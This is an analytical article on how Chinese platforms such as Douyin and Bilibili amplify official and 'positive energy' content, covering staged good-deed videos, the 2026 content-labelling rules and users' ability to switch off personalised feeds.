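| Central | 544 | 305,371 | 561 |
| Province | 2,473 | 1,327,555 | 537 |
| City | 6,158 | 1,886,783 | 306 |
| County | 9,509 | 1,621,812 | 171 |

Central accounts posted the most videos per account but only 6% of the total. Official accounts' combined output grew by almost half over the year, from about 11,500 videos a day in the first month to about 16,900 a day at the end. Official videos could therefore have taken up about 50% more space on users' screens without the platform changing anything.

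Trained coders watched a random sample of 18,571 videos and classed nearly 49% as propaganda, which Lu and colleagues define as content intended to make people view the regime more favourably. Central accounts posted more about ideology, leaders and national strength. Local accounts mostly posted practical announcements and what Lu and colleagues call "moral society" videos, which show people doing good deeds and wrongdoers being punished. In one, a nine-year-old girl carries a lost toddler to the police. In another, a health worker who stayed at work while her mother was dying bows towards her home town.

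Official speeches often call this kind of content "positive energy." The two papers define propaganda differently, so the gap between the 49% and the 34% from the trending page is not evidence that official accounts became more propagandistic. The 2022 paper counts a notice about road closures as propaganda but not a story about a delivery rider's rescue, and the 2025 paper does the reverse.

The researchers could also compare official accounts with others on the trending page, but only for 1 to 17 June 2020. Among trending videos from non-official accounts, 86.2% were entertainment or sensational clips, 2.4% were about nationalism, and less than 1% were about Party ideology. Moral-society content was also scarce. Official accounts were therefore a major source of the uplifting videos on the page. A platform that has to fill prominent places with "positive energy" may turn to official accounts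 simply because other accounts supply so little of that content.

#### Where the material starts

In traditional propaganda, local media copy what central outlets produce. To test whether this still holds, Lu and colleagues used software to score how similar videos were, frame by frame, and checked which account had posted first. Only about 10% of local videos matched a central one. The share peaked on 22 May 2021, when the rice scientist Yuan Longping died, but was still less than half.

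On the sampled days, 59,514 of the central accounts' videos had a local match, and local accounts had posted 32,930 of those (55%) first. The paper calls this flow from local to central accounts the predominant pattern, but that is true only of the matched videos. Because 69% of central videos had no local match, those that local accounts posted first were about 17% of all central videos on those days. Posting first also doesn't prove that the central account copied the local one, because both may have taken the clip from somebody else.

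Among the videos that central accounts posted, those of local origin drew more likes, comments and shares than those that originated at the centre. *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, says more broadly that local government videos get a bigger response than centrally produced ones. The paper it summarises did not test that, because it compared only videos that central accounts had posted. Central editors have thousands of local clips to choose from and presumably pick those that have already done well, while an ordinary county video, such as one about a power cut, may get hardly any response.

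Still, the selection itself may explain why the system works. Lu and colleagues argue that a platform cannot solve the state's problem by pushing the same official clip to everyone, because many people will swipe past it or leave. A large and varied supply gives the recommender official clips to show to people with very different tastes. It also reduces how much the ranking has to favor official content, because thousands of accounts experimenting every day will produce more clips that need only a modest boost than one newsroom in Beijing could.

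### What Bilibili recommends next

Neither Douyin paper studies the recommender. The most direct attempt to do so is *Recommending the State* (Lu, Liu and Zhou, 2026), which examines Bilibili, a video site that mostly carries entertainment and has both a trending page and personalised feeds. Yingdan Lu, the lead author of both Douyin papers, presented the study at a conference in Cape Town in June 2026, and a version has since appeared in the *Journal of Communication*.

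*Impacts of Social Media Algorithms on The Amplification of Chinese State Propaganda* (Bruns, 2026) contains the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a talk about a study of Bilibili. The researchers recorded the site's 100 trending videos every hour for 91 days, and the videos it recommended from them. They also matched 195 state accounts with 193 non-state ones, collected the videos on those accounts' homepages and looked at what Bilibili recommended after each video.

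After a trending video from a state account, more than 80% of the recommended videos also came from state accounts. The share was also very high after videos from the state accounts' homepages, and much higher than after videos from the homepages of matched non-state accounts. It was lower for state entertainment than for state news and politics.

#### Separating promotion from volume

Comparing the recommendations that follow state and non-state videos separates the recommender's influence from the effect of the number of official videos available. Every list of recommendations draws on the same stock of videos. If only the number of state videos mattered, they would make up the same share of the list whatever the viewer had just watched. They make up a much larger share after a state video, so something in the selection must favour them there.

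A recommender could lead from one state video to another without favoring the state. Recommenders usually suggest videos that are on similar subjects, from the same account, or popular with the same viewers, and each of these criteria would lead from one state news clip to another. State outlets also dominate news, so a recommender that matched only subjects would find mostly state videos to show after a report on a Politburo meeting. It would find many more private videos to show after a comedy sketch, so the share of state videos would fall, as it does in the study.

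Lu, Liu and Zhou interpret the difference between subjects as a balance between the state's interests and the company's. This is plausible, but matching videos by subject would produce the same pattern. A sharper test would compare what the site recommends after a state video and a non-state video about the same event.

It also matters how often viewers get into official content in the first place. Suppose someone always follows one of the recommendations at random. Let *a* be the chance that a state video leads to another state video and *b* the chance that a non-state video leads to a state one. In the long run, the share of state videos this person watches settles at

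share = b ÷ (b + 1 − a)

If a state video leads to another 80% of the time, a viewer who has started on state videos sees five in a row on average. The share of state videos in what this viewer watches over the long run also depends on how often other videos lead to state videos. If that happens 2% of the time, the share is only 9%, and if it happens 20% of the time, the share is half. The 2% and 20% are invented, and Bruns does not report the real figure. The 80% shows that Bilibili keeps people in official content once they are there, but not how many people this affects.

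The researchers ran a simulation of this kind over many steps. Recommendations that began with state news and politics remained dominated by them. Those that began with state entertainment moved away sooner, and those that began with non-state videos diversified faster. A viewer who watches some official political videos and keeps being shown more is in an information cocoon by the usual definition. A platform that followed Article 12 and spread out similar items of every kind would also break up runs of official videos.

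### Inside personalised feeds

Hot lists are poor evidence about the personalised stream. In 2020, Douyin users had to leave the videos that played automatically, tap the search button and open a topic to reach the trending page, and many may rarely have done so. Researchers use sock-puppet audits to study the stream itself.

Shi and Li (2025), in *News Diversity Under Algorithms*, ran a series of such experiments on Douyin. They found that personalised news covered a wider range of categories than it would have by chance, and that the algorithm widened that range more than users' choices did. They also estimated how much users could balance their news by broadening their interests or engaging with clips outside those interests.

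This seems to contradict the audit that Zhang Nan and colleagues ran in February 2022, in which a news app soon showed an account with a military interest almost only military content. Both can be right, because a recommender may fill a feed with one hobby and still spread the news items in it across politics, crime and the economy. The artificial users also behaved differently, and a recommender that follows behaviour will respond differently.

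The variety of subjects in a feed is weak evidence of how much official content it contains. Ten clips about ten subjects could all come from state media, or from ten bloggers. A platform could even increase variety by adding official news to the feed of someone who never asked for it, and it would also be following Article 6 by doing so.

Huang, Shi and Chen (2024) come closer to measuring how positive the content is in *Reconstituting News Value in the Algorithmic Context*. They used artificial accounts on a leading but unnamed Chinese short-video platform and measured qualities that journalists traditionally use to decide what is news, such as timeliness, novelty, closeness to the audience, prominence and importance. They also measured whether the emotion in each news video was positive or negative, and how strong it was.

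All of these qualities changed significantly between experimental settings. Huang and colleagues describe them as elastic, growing stronger or weaker depending on the algorithm and the user's preferences. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that makes everyone's news equally cheerful. A platform might still favour positive news within the limits of each user's taste. Feeds would then differ in tone, but all would be more positive than they would otherwise have been.

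Emotion is also only a rough proxy for positive energy. Software that scores a video's mood would rate the sad clip of the health worker bowing towards her dead mother as negative, although officials would approve of it. It would rate a cheerful prank as positive, even if the prank served no value on the official list.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found earlier audits hard to reproduce and their findings short-lived. It also points out that artificial accounts lack the variety of real people. Lingering on a video can change what the recommender shows next, so an account that watches every clip for the same length of time behaves unlike any human user. The Chinese experiments have the same problems. Studies of TikTok abroad, such as one described by PsyPost that ran searches from accounts posing as American 16-year-olds, test a different app under different laws.

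### Four explanations for the same screen

If four of the first ten videos in a user's feed come from official accounts, the recommender may have favoured them, staff may have placed them there, official accounts may have posted so much that four was to be expected, or people may like them. There is some evidence for each explanation.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
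| The ranking favours official accounts | On Bilibili, state videos mostly lead to other state videos | Official and other clips with the same predicted response, shown at different rates |
| Staff place the content | Douyin has promoted topics together with ministries | Records of manual changes |
| Official accounts post more | Their daily output on Douyin rose by almost half in a year | The official share of all the clips that competed for the same places |
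| Viewers like it | Official clips are bright and short, like popular ones | Likes per viewer, rather than total likes |

Upload volume alone cannot explain why official accounts posted 42.5% of Douyin's trending videos. These accounts posted about 14,000 videos a day in 2020 and 2021. Even if Douyin received only one million uploads a day in 2020, about a hundredth of today's number, official accounts would have posted about 1.4% of them.

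But very few uploads are about a trending topic. When there is a forest fire, for example, a provincial broadcaster probably has footage of it within hours, so official accounts might already post 40% of the videos about the fire before the platform does anything. The platform's influence would then lie in choosing which topics trend.

Staff have certainly placed some topics by hand. Lu and Pan cite a 2018 collaboration between Douyin and the police ministry to promote a topic saluting "my super hero", which called for support for the police and army. In 2019, government departments and official media promoted a topic called "Red Memory" around the Party's anniversary. Neither case shows how common manual placement is.

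To infer what the state intended, Lu and Pan separately examined trending topics that only official accounts had covered, since these seemed most likely to have been listed at the state's request. Propaganda made up a larger share of the videos on these topics, accounting for 49.8% of those from government and Party accounts and about 37% of those from evening papers and broadcasters. The researchers conclude that official accounts post non-propaganda material deliberately.

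The study's weak point is that it identifies requested topics by whether only official accounts covered them. One such topic was a rise in the price of helmets for electric bikes, which a ministry seems unlikely to have insisted on. Other people may just have had nothing to add. The method would also miss a topic that officials did request if even one ordinary user posted about it.

Official accounts have learned to make videos with features that earlier research links with attention. Lu and Pan found that official accounts' trending videos were brighter than those of any other type of account, about as short as ordinary users' videos, and similar to celebrities' videos in their use of warm colours. However, the official videos showed fewer faces, which should attract less attention, and the paper did not test whether the features caused anyone to watch.

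A platform can increase a clip's likes by showing it to more people. If two clips each have 10,000 likes, but 200,000 people saw the first and a million saw the second, then 5% of viewers liked the first and 1% liked the second. The second may have got as many likes because the platform promoted it. Lu and colleagues measured likes, comments and shares but not how many people Douyin had shown each video to, so the stronger response to videos of local origin could reflect better clips, wider distribution or both.

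Data on views per clip would let researchers test whether a recommender gives official clips a bonus. A bonus would put some official clips in the feed in place of clips that viewers would have liked more. Among clips that only just made it into the feed, official ones should then get fewer likes per viewer than the rest. An average over all clips could miss this difference, because a few very popular rescue videos could offset many dull announcements that got in because of the bonus.

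None of the studies separates all four causes. The Bilibili study comes closest, because its comparison rules out the size of the stock as the only explanation. It does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from similar subjects, viewers' habits or a rule favouring the state. Lu and colleagues measure what official accounts supply, and the trending-page study measures what ended up on one list. Douyin could measure the effect of any bonus by switching it off for a random group of users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. Platforms routinely run such tests, but none has published one on this question.

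### Before and after March 2022

To show that the Provisions changed feeds, a study would need at least to take the same measurement on the same platform before and after 1 March 2022. The Douyin studies use data from 2020 and 2021, and Zhang Nan and colleagues' audit also ended before the rules took effect. Bruns gives no collection dates for the Bilibili study. Its 80% also can't meaningfully be compared with the 42.5% on Douyin, because the first figure describes what follows a state video and the second describes a whole list.

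Even the 2020 data are not a clean baseline, because Lu and Pan began recording in March 2020, the month the CAC's earlier content rules took effect. Those rules already covered hot lists, so the official share of the trending page may reflect them, which would have left less for the Provisions to change. But the share may have been just as high in 2019, before those rules took effect.

*BiliPicks* (Liu, 2026), a dataset that appeared in October 2026, could help answer this question. It covers 13,758 videos from 371 issues of Bilibili's weekly video recommendations. The issues run from March 2019 to May 2026, which gives about three years of data before the Provisions and four after. The dataset also includes the public names of the 4,407 uploaders, few enough for a small team to sort into official and other accounts.

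Liu's paper does not sort the videos by whether they are official or "positive". It compares the first and last 26 issues of Bilibili's editorially selected series and finds that mobile games, history and the humanities, and popular science gained the largest shares, while single-player games lost the most. The words in viewers' comments also became more positive, with the average score rising from 0.154 to 0.282. But the score measures the commenters' language, and a change between 2019 and 2026 could have many causes. A researcher would have to look for a break around March 2022, using shares because the average issue grew from 13 videos to almost 47. A break would show that Bilibili had changed what it chose to recommend publicly, but its personalised feeds might have changed more, less or not at all.

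## Do creators game a feed that rewards "positive" content?

Some creators stage good deeds to win followers, and the CAC calls the result "false positive energy". It used the phrase on 10 July 2026 in *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台*, a notice about accounts it had punished. In one invented story, a Bentley owner rescued newlyweds abandoned on a motorway. In another, a climber saved a homeless woman deep in the mountains. A reviewer or a model screening for positive energy could easily have accepted both, because a staged rescue looks the same on screen as a real one.

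### Staged rescues and invented hardship

Legal Daily's *短视频摆拍舆情主要类型及传播特点* (2026), a study of six staged videos, describes a mountain rescue of this kind that police investigated in Lijiang, in the south-western province of Yunnan. Two people from Harbin had made short videos for five years and had noticed that scenes of misery and rescue won followers. They wrote a script, found a wig and a torn padded jacket, and paid a woman 90 yuan a day (about $13) to shiver in the corner of a hut until a blogger arrived with food and bedding. They planned to sell goods by live stream once they had an audience.

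Between 28 and 30 March 2026 the pair posted more than ten clips from two accounts, and the clips drew nearly 80,000 plays in total. Some viewers wanted to send money or go there to help. Others noticed that the homeless woman had pale skin and the hut had no rubbish around it. On 26 April the police announced five days' detention for each organiser and two days for the actress. The pair also lost their accounts.

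Other sellers use AI-generated characters instead of an actress. *拍短视频卖惨博流量 转头就“上链接”* (CCTV News, 2026) describes a boy called Xiaohai who lies crying in a dark room and begs for the one last order he needs in a sales contest. In the next shot he sits up and advertises multigrain cakes. The reporter found many near-identical boys on Douyin, and viewers recognised that Xiaohai was AI-generated. Sellers use apps to make new versions by changing the background and a few lines. A 79-year-old who believed Xiaohai was real set out to travel thousands of kilometres to visit him, but railway police intervened. Several platforms had removed the clips by the time the report appeared in October 2026.

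Charity is another common subject for faked content. 闪电新闻's *AI漫评丨自导自演网络催捐闹剧 别消费公众善意* (2026) reports that a person surnamed Yao in Gansu province posed as a teacher who supported pupils financially, then staged a quarrel in which pupils made threats to get more money. The police took criminal measures against Yao for disrupting order online. The commentary also mentions people who collect donations with stolen footage of patients, and others who hurt animals to film a rescue.

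The CAC's July notice also covers accounts that posed as food couriers in scenes such as a single father delivering meals with his child. One account had "positive energy" in its name. The CAC muted or closed all of these accounts.

A staged collision in Beijing attracted much more attention. On 8 May a visually impaired blogger with 1.39 million followers posted a video in which a man on an electric bike hit her on a pavement strip for blind people and then scolded her. A pop singer denounced the rider at a concert. CCTV News (2026), in *“热搜视频”可能是假的！*, explains how police uncovered the staging. The blogger told traffic police that the collision had happened around noon and that she did not want to pursue it. The light looked wrong for noon, and officers worked out that it had been about seven in the evening. They then found that her movements around Beijing overlapped heavily with those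 of the rider, who ran the account with her.

On 16 May police announced criminal measures against both, and the platform closed the account. According to Legal Daily, a Weibo hashtag about the hoax passed 100 million reads, so the exposure may have drawn a bigger audience than the video. Whether the video counts as positive is debatable. It contained no good deed, but viewers were meant to side with a disabled woman against a bully.

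#### Patriotic accounts

Neither Legal Daily's six cases nor the examples in the July notice include an account that made money from patriotism. The closest recent cases involve police imagery. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a user surnamed Han, who tried to gain followers with AI-generated videos of himself in uniform in front of police vehicles and insignia. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) reports that another user, surnamed Huang, received an administrative penalty for promoting a business with fake interviews of people in police uniform.

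This is weak evidence that patriotic marketing is rare. Police can find the actress and prove that a rescue never happened, but someone who praises the country only for money may never make a claim that police can disprove. Officials also have little reason to discourage the praise.

### When the bonus goes to the fake

In the earlier example, a prank video (A) had a ranking score of 0.84 and a video of a real rescue (B) had 0.73. If the platform adds 0.15 to the score of any video labeled positive, B rises to 0.88 and ranks above A, as the regulator would like.

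Now a creator uploads video C, a staged rescue. The creator can choose the camera angle, repeat a take and put the most moving moment at the start, which the people who filmed the real rescue could not do. The viewer has a 0.50 chance of finishing C, compared with 0.45 for B. The chance of a like is the same, at 0.10, and the chance of a share is 0.025. With the same value weights as before, C scores 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80.

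| Invented video | No bonus | Bonus of 0.15 for the positive label | Same bonus, but C admits that it is fiction and loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a prank | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B, a real rescue | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| C, a staged rescue | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The bonus that the platform meant for B puts C first. It can't change the order of the two rescues, since both get it, and C was already 0.07 ahead. The label records how a video looks, and C looks at least as good as B. (This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.)

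The platform could scale the bonus by its estimate of the chance that a clip is genuine. If it were certain about B, C would stay in first place until the estimate for C fell below about 53%. Few platforms could estimate this well from the video alone. In the real cases, the evidence came from shopkeepers, traffic police and the movements of the people involved. Douyin's user juries would not help much either, because jurors could rarely check a claim.

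Fakes can also hurt the real rescue by making viewers doubt it. Zhu Wei, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that if people hear "wolf" too often, nobody will believe it when something real happens. If doubtful viewers swipe past B, its score falls, and the prank can return to first place even with C gone.

### Would people stage these videos anyway?

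C beats B even without a bonus, so the real cases are hard to interpret. The Lijiang pair chose rescues because such clips won followers. Nothing in the police account suggests that they knew or cared whether a recommender favoured positive energy. Legal Daily describes the usual business as starting an account, gaining followers and then selling them goods. Any strong emotion will work for the first two steps.

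The other cases in its study support this, because most of them have nothing positive about them.

| Staged video, 2026 | What it appealed to | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue of a homeless woman, Lijiang | Kindness | Nearly 80,000 plays for more than ten clips |
| Girl buys a bottle of expensive liquor for 50 yuan at a school market | Surprise | More than 1.65 million views |
| Child narrowly escapes a kidnapper, Luzhou | Fear | More than 5,000 reposts |
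| Divorced parents both refuse to take their child, Shenyang | Anger | More than 28 million reads for a Weibo hashtag |

The figures measure different things, and Legal Daily chose cases that had attracted public attention. Still, of the two that can be compared, the rescue got fewer views.

China.com's *女老板罚跪员工实为摆拍* (2026) shows how views can encourage a creator to stage more videos. In February, an organiser surnamed Zhou hired four people for a video about a bullying boss, which got 283,000 views. Zhou then hired ten people at 55 yuan each (about $8) for two hours, nine of them to kneel in a street in Changsha while the tenth berated them. The second video got 370,000 views. Police became suspicious because the person filming wore a mask and one account had posted three versions from different angles, and local shopkeepers remembered seeing the rehearsal.

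Zhou's cast cost 550 yuan, or about one yuan per 670 views. If the Lijiang actress worked for three days, she cost about one yuan per 300 plays. Two cases are far too few to support a general rule, and these figures leave out props and travel, but they don't suggest that fake kindness draws a larger audience per yuan than fake cruelty.

A bonus might therefore change what creators fake more than how many of them do it. In the invented example, the bonus changes a creator's best way to win first place from making a prank to staging a rescue. If real creators respond this way, a platform that starts rewarding positive content will see more staged rescues and fewer staged quarrels, which will look like progress if it counts positive videos.

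### The labels of 2026

A CAC investigation of short-video platforms that ended in July 2025 targeted scripted videos and fake personas, among other things, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Internet Information Office concluded investigation into alleged distribution of harmful content*. In 2026 the regulator tried to make creators declare what they were posting.

Twelve platforms, including Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and Taobao, began a trial in March. In May the CAC extended it to all platforms and made choosing a label a required step before posting a short video. CCTV News lists the six labels that every platform must offer:

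- contains fictional or acted content;
- contains AI-generated content;
- contains marketing information;
- reposted content;
- personal opinion;
- no label needed.

The last label, which viewers do not see, is for clips that record real life. Platforms may also add their own labels, such as Kuaishou's warning not to imitate dangerous acts. According to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026), platforms had until the end of May to install the labels and had to deal with unlabelled videos, including old ones, before December.

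Yicai Global (2026) reports that by the May announcement, the CAC had counted more than 520,000 videos removed and more than 68,000 accounts penalised since January. The July notice reported another 241,000-plus videos removed and 21,000-plus accounts penalised over nearly two months. Platforms had also corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, more than five for every video they removed.

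Both totals work out at roughly 4,000 removals a day, while users upload nearly 100 million videos a day to Douyin alone. The two counts may cover slightly different offences, since China Daily says the first covers staged and other rule-breaking videos, and the CAC says the second covers breaches of the labelling rule.

### Is a label one more thing to fake?

The creator of C can choose between two labels. The accurate one, "Contains fictional or acted content", drops the video from first place to last in the example if the platform withholds the bonus from fiction. The creator can keep the bonus by falsely selecting "No label needed". The more a platform rewards positive clips presented as real, the more a creator loses by labeling acted content honestly.

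Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told CCTV News that platforms should lower the ranking weight of staged fakes and give more exposure to positive content such as science and legal education. Demoting fakes is sensible if the platform finds them itself, but if it relies on creators to declare them, it penalises those who do.

A platform could instead let labelled fiction keep the bonus. A drama about a firefighter can promote courage without deceiving anyone, and the rule allows it. C's makers would then lose nothing by labelling it as fiction, provided viewers did not mind the label. But C would continue to rank above the real rescue, and viewers who missed the small white text would still think it was real.

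The list also has gaps. A Xiaohai clip is an acted, AI-generated advertisement, but under the rule as CCTV News describes it, the creator picks only one label. A seller who picked "marketing" would be labeling the clip accurately without telling buyers that the boy does not exist, although separate rules already require labels on AI content.

Creators often ignore those separate rules. In February 2026, the authorities announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). In October, five months after the six labels became compulsory, CCTV News found AI-generated "doctors" on Kuaishou who appeared in operating theatres and wards to recommend products. The accounts had between 94,000 and 4.93 million followers,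 and only some labelled the doctor as AI-generated.

The rule makes enforcement easier. Before it, officials had to argue that a staged rescue had misled people or disturbed public order. Now they only need to show that the clip was acted and that its creator did not say so, and the false declaration is on record. Viewers never see "no label needed", so falsely choosing it doesn't make a clip more credible to them. It helps the creator only if the platform uses the declaration in ranking.

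### Rules for influencers and their agencies

Two other measures from 2026 apply to the people who profit. In January, China Daily reported that the CAC had listed 13 kinds of conduct forbidden to influencers. They may not invent personal experiences, impersonate others, exaggerate what a product does, or post, without a clear disclaimer, staged content that could mislead the public (Xu, 2026, *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors*). The list is meant for high-profile accounts, so it probably would not have covered the Lijiang pair, with nearly 80,000 plays. The blogger who staged the Beijing collision had 1.39 million followers and did so less than four months after the list appeared.

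The second measure covers content agencies, known in China as MCNs, which plan, produce and market videos for creators and find them advertisers. Legal Daily reports that some have recruited blind people as presenters, given them scripts and coached them. Closing one presenter's account has little effect on an agency that has many others.

Five government departments issued rules for these agencies on 29 May, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2026. *全链条治理流量造假* (CCTV News, 2026) gives fake personas and the pursuit of traffic as reasons for the rules. An agency must register under a specified description of its business, appoint a person responsible for content and employ a team that fits its size. Platforms must check agencies before working with them, according to a question-and-answer guide from 贵州广播电视台. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules* (Zheng, 2026) lists fabricating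 topics, speculating and recycling old news among the banned practices. The rules also bar children under 16 from hosting live streams.

An agency that breaches these duties risks a platform refusing to work with it. But a staged rescue that sells cakes still earns the same commission as before until someone detects it. The rules also don't cover people who work without an agency, as the Lijiang pair and Zhou seem to have done.

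Zhejiang Online reports that at a meeting on the new rules in Hangzhou on 31 August, the provincial regulator told agencies and platforms to steer traffic towards good and to encourage hosts to specialise in high-quality positive material. It also gave them a checklist for self-inspection. An agency could respond by looking for people who have done something admirable, but scripting a good deed would be quicker.

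### How common is it?

Nobody outside the platforms can say what share of positive videos is staged, and the platforms may not know either. The known cases came to light because viewers spotted pale skin or a reporter noticed that a boy had too many accounts. A convincing fake with modest sales would not appear among them.

The removal counts don't show how often creators fake good deeds, because they also rise when inspectors work harder and they mix false rescues with family quarrels, unlabelled advertisements and invented crimes. The CAC has not published how many of the 761,000 or so videos in its two counts imitated good deeds, or how many uploads carry each of the six labels. The label figures would at least show whether creators of rescue videos ever admit to acting.

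To find out whether ranking bonuses cause staging, researchers would need a platform to disclose when it introduced a bonus for positive clips and how large it was. They could then compare staged rescues with staged quarrels before and after that date, since a general rise in fakery would affect both, while a bonus should mainly increase the rescues. They would also need to check random samples of rescue and quarrel clips by tracing the people in them, because the fakes viewers report are likely to be the clumsiest.

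## Can users switch the feed off or widen it?

Chinese users have had the right to turn off personalised recommendation since March 2022. Since 2025, several large apps have also offered tools meant to widen what a personalised feed shows. These controls work only if users can find them and using them changes what the app recommends.

### What the recommender does without personal data

According to *高德算法原理说明*, a public notice from Alibaba's map app Amap, the app gathers device information, usage logs and other data that the user has authorised, infers the preferences of groups of users, and orders hotels, restaurants and other places to match. After an opt-out, an app like this should stop using the person's history, but it would probably still need the phone's location to list places in the right city. Article 17 does not make clear whether a location, or the last few clips someone watched,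 counts as an individual characteristic.

In a system like Douyin's, the opt-out would first affect candidate selection. Without the user's history, the numbers describing them would be much the same as everyone else's, so the company would have to fall back on videos that are popular, recent or local. The prediction model would then estimate how an average viewer would respond. The value weights and any bonus for positive clips would stay the same.

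Averages are hard on minority tastes. Suppose one user in ten loves birdwatching and has a 90% chance of finishing a video about cranes, while everyone else has a 10% chance. The average is 18%. A comedy clip that anyone has a 50% chance of finishing will beat the cranes in every opted-out feed, including the birdwatchers'. (The numbers are invented.)

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment with 555,800 Alibaba customers that simulated a ban on using personal data in the recommendations on its shopping home page. The recommendations became concentrated on fewer products, and clicks, browsing and sales all fell sharply. Purchases fell by 81%, according to Harvard Business Review (2024), which adds that mainstream products and larger sellers gained exposure. Large, well-known merchants lost little, while small specialist ones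 suffered most, according to a USC Marshall summary with the same title as the paper.

The shopping experiment may not fully apply to video apps, which can show widely liked videos in a way that a shop can't. Still, it suggests that opting out makes the service less useful, even if the company does nothing to degrade it. It also suggests that opting out makes different people's feeds more alike. On a video app, that could increase the amount of official content someone sees. Official accounts supplied more of Douyin's trending videos in 2020 than any other group, so a feed of popular clips might contain more official videos than a birdwatcher's personalized feed did.

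### Finding the switch

Turning off personalised recommendation on Amap takes five taps: "Me", "Settings", "About Amap", "Privacy settings" and then the switch itself. Few people would look for a recommendation setting under "About Amap". The company seems to expect that some users won't find the switch, because it tells them in its notice to contact customer service if they can't.

Douyin's switch also took five taps in May 2024, through "Me", a menu icon, "Settings" and "Privacy settings", according to the short guide *How to set up and cancel Douyin personalized recommendations* (DDD, 2024). The path may have changed since then. The guide warns that content becomes random and irrelevant after users opt out.

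Some opt-outs also expired. *早该如此*, a July 2022 column by Ji Yu in a Shanghai evening newspaper, described a case before the city's Jinshan district court. A law student had sued a well-known social platform because it let users turn off personalised advertising for only six months, then restored it automatically. The court held that a company needs express consent to use data in this way, and that it may not put a time limit on a refusal and then resume. Ji suspected that other platforms did the same.

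The case concerned advertisements, but the student relied on the Personal Information Protection Law's right to refuse personalised pushes, which also applies to feeds. A feed that switched itself back on should therefore fail for the same reason. The official checklist for the 2024 campaign addressed a related tactic, repeated pop-ups asking users to opt back in.

### A test in the first week

The day after the Provisions took effect, the news site Guancha published an article by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who had tried the new switches on Taobao, a shopping app, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. An English version appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong supported the rules and called them a world first, but foresaw three difficulties.

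One was that inspectors would struggle to verify whether companies had really assessed their algorithms, since a recommender's effects appear only in long-run statistics.

Xiong also doubted that companies were telling users about the switch "in a conspicuous manner". Even a professional who was looking for the setting took some time to find it in several major apps. Xiong argued that companies have every reason to hide it, because a function most people can't find might as well not exist. The article suggests reversing the default, so that a company would need a user's express permission before personalising anything.

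The third difficulty was what Xiong called a slowdown, in which the company turns off personalisation when asked but makes the resulting feed so poor that people switch back. On Zhihu, the personalised items disappeared after the opt-out, but by Xiong's rough count, the app's "Select" page then showed no more than three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept coming back, and several times the same item appeared twice on the first page. None of the popular material on Zhihu's own hot list appeared on the page.

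Xiong suspected that Zhihu had done this on purpose to wear users down. That may be right, since Zhihu could easily have filled the page from its hot list. But Zhihu may also have rushed to meet the deadline by connecting the page to a small pool of hand-picked answers, then not bothered to improve it. One person's count on one app cannot show which explanation is right, and this one was made in the first days of a new rule. The 2024 checklist addresses poor pages like this by requiring apps to remain usable after a user opts out, but nobody has defined how many new items a day are enough.

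### People paid to log out

Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere have paid people to use Douyin without personalisation. The first experiment ran for four weeks from 31 May 2022, three months after the Provisions took effect. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao et al., 2022) sets out a plan for three groups of 75 people, drawn from students and the general public. One group used Douyin as usual, one stopped using it, and one logged out "so that the algorithm stops working".

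In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), people in the logged-out group used Douyin significantly less after the experiment than the control group did. They also said they worked or studied more efficiently, and thought worse of Douyin. People who had given up Douyin altogether went back to their old habits, and their mental health was worse than the control group's.

This is some of the best evidence on what happens to people without a personalised feed, but it doesn't test the opt-out itself. Logging out also removes friends, messages and followed accounts, and losing any of these could explain why people used the app less. Logging out may not have stopped personalisation either. In Zhang Nan and colleagues' audit three months earlier, one news app tied its recommendations to the phone, whichever account was logged in. If Douyin did the same, the logged-out group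 still had partly personalised feeds, and a complete opt-out might have a larger effect.

*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a plan for a second log-out experiment, which was to run from December 2024 to January 2025. It paid participants 10 yuan (about $1.40) for each week they followed the instructions and used a program to check eight times a day whether their accounts were online. Participants also sent screenshots of their phones' screen-time reports, which would show how long they used the app as guests. One question asked whether they would be willing to use Douyin's opt-out, with "uncertain" as a possible answer. The answers would at least show how many people like the idea, though people often say they will change a setting and then don't.

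### The tools of 2025

During the campaign that began in November 2024, regulators pressed the platforms to deal with information cocoons. Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that the CAC presented the results on 22 May 2025. Douyin had introduced a "content preference evaluation", which lets users review what they recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. The CAC said that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also improved user choice, variety and transparency, but gave less detail on how. One of its officials conceded that some functions worked poorly.

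The announcement described the controls users have but not how using them affects the ranking. The table combines the tools in Dou's report with others in use by September 2026. Its last column is inferred from how recommenders usually work.

| Tool | What it offers the user | Where it would probably act |
|---|---|---|
| Content preference evaluation | A view of recent content, and a way to adjust preferences | The user's profile in candidate selection, or a bonus or penalty for each subject in the ranking score |
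| "Explore More" | Content from outside the usual range, at one tap | A wider shortlist, or a stricter variety rule in re-ordering |
| "One-click cocoon breaking" | The same, to judge by its name | As above, or a reset of the user's profile |
| "Cocoon assessment" | A report on how narrow the feed is | Nowhere, unless the user acts on the report |
| Usage-management assistant | Help with managing use of the app | Outside the ranking, if it only tracks or limits time |

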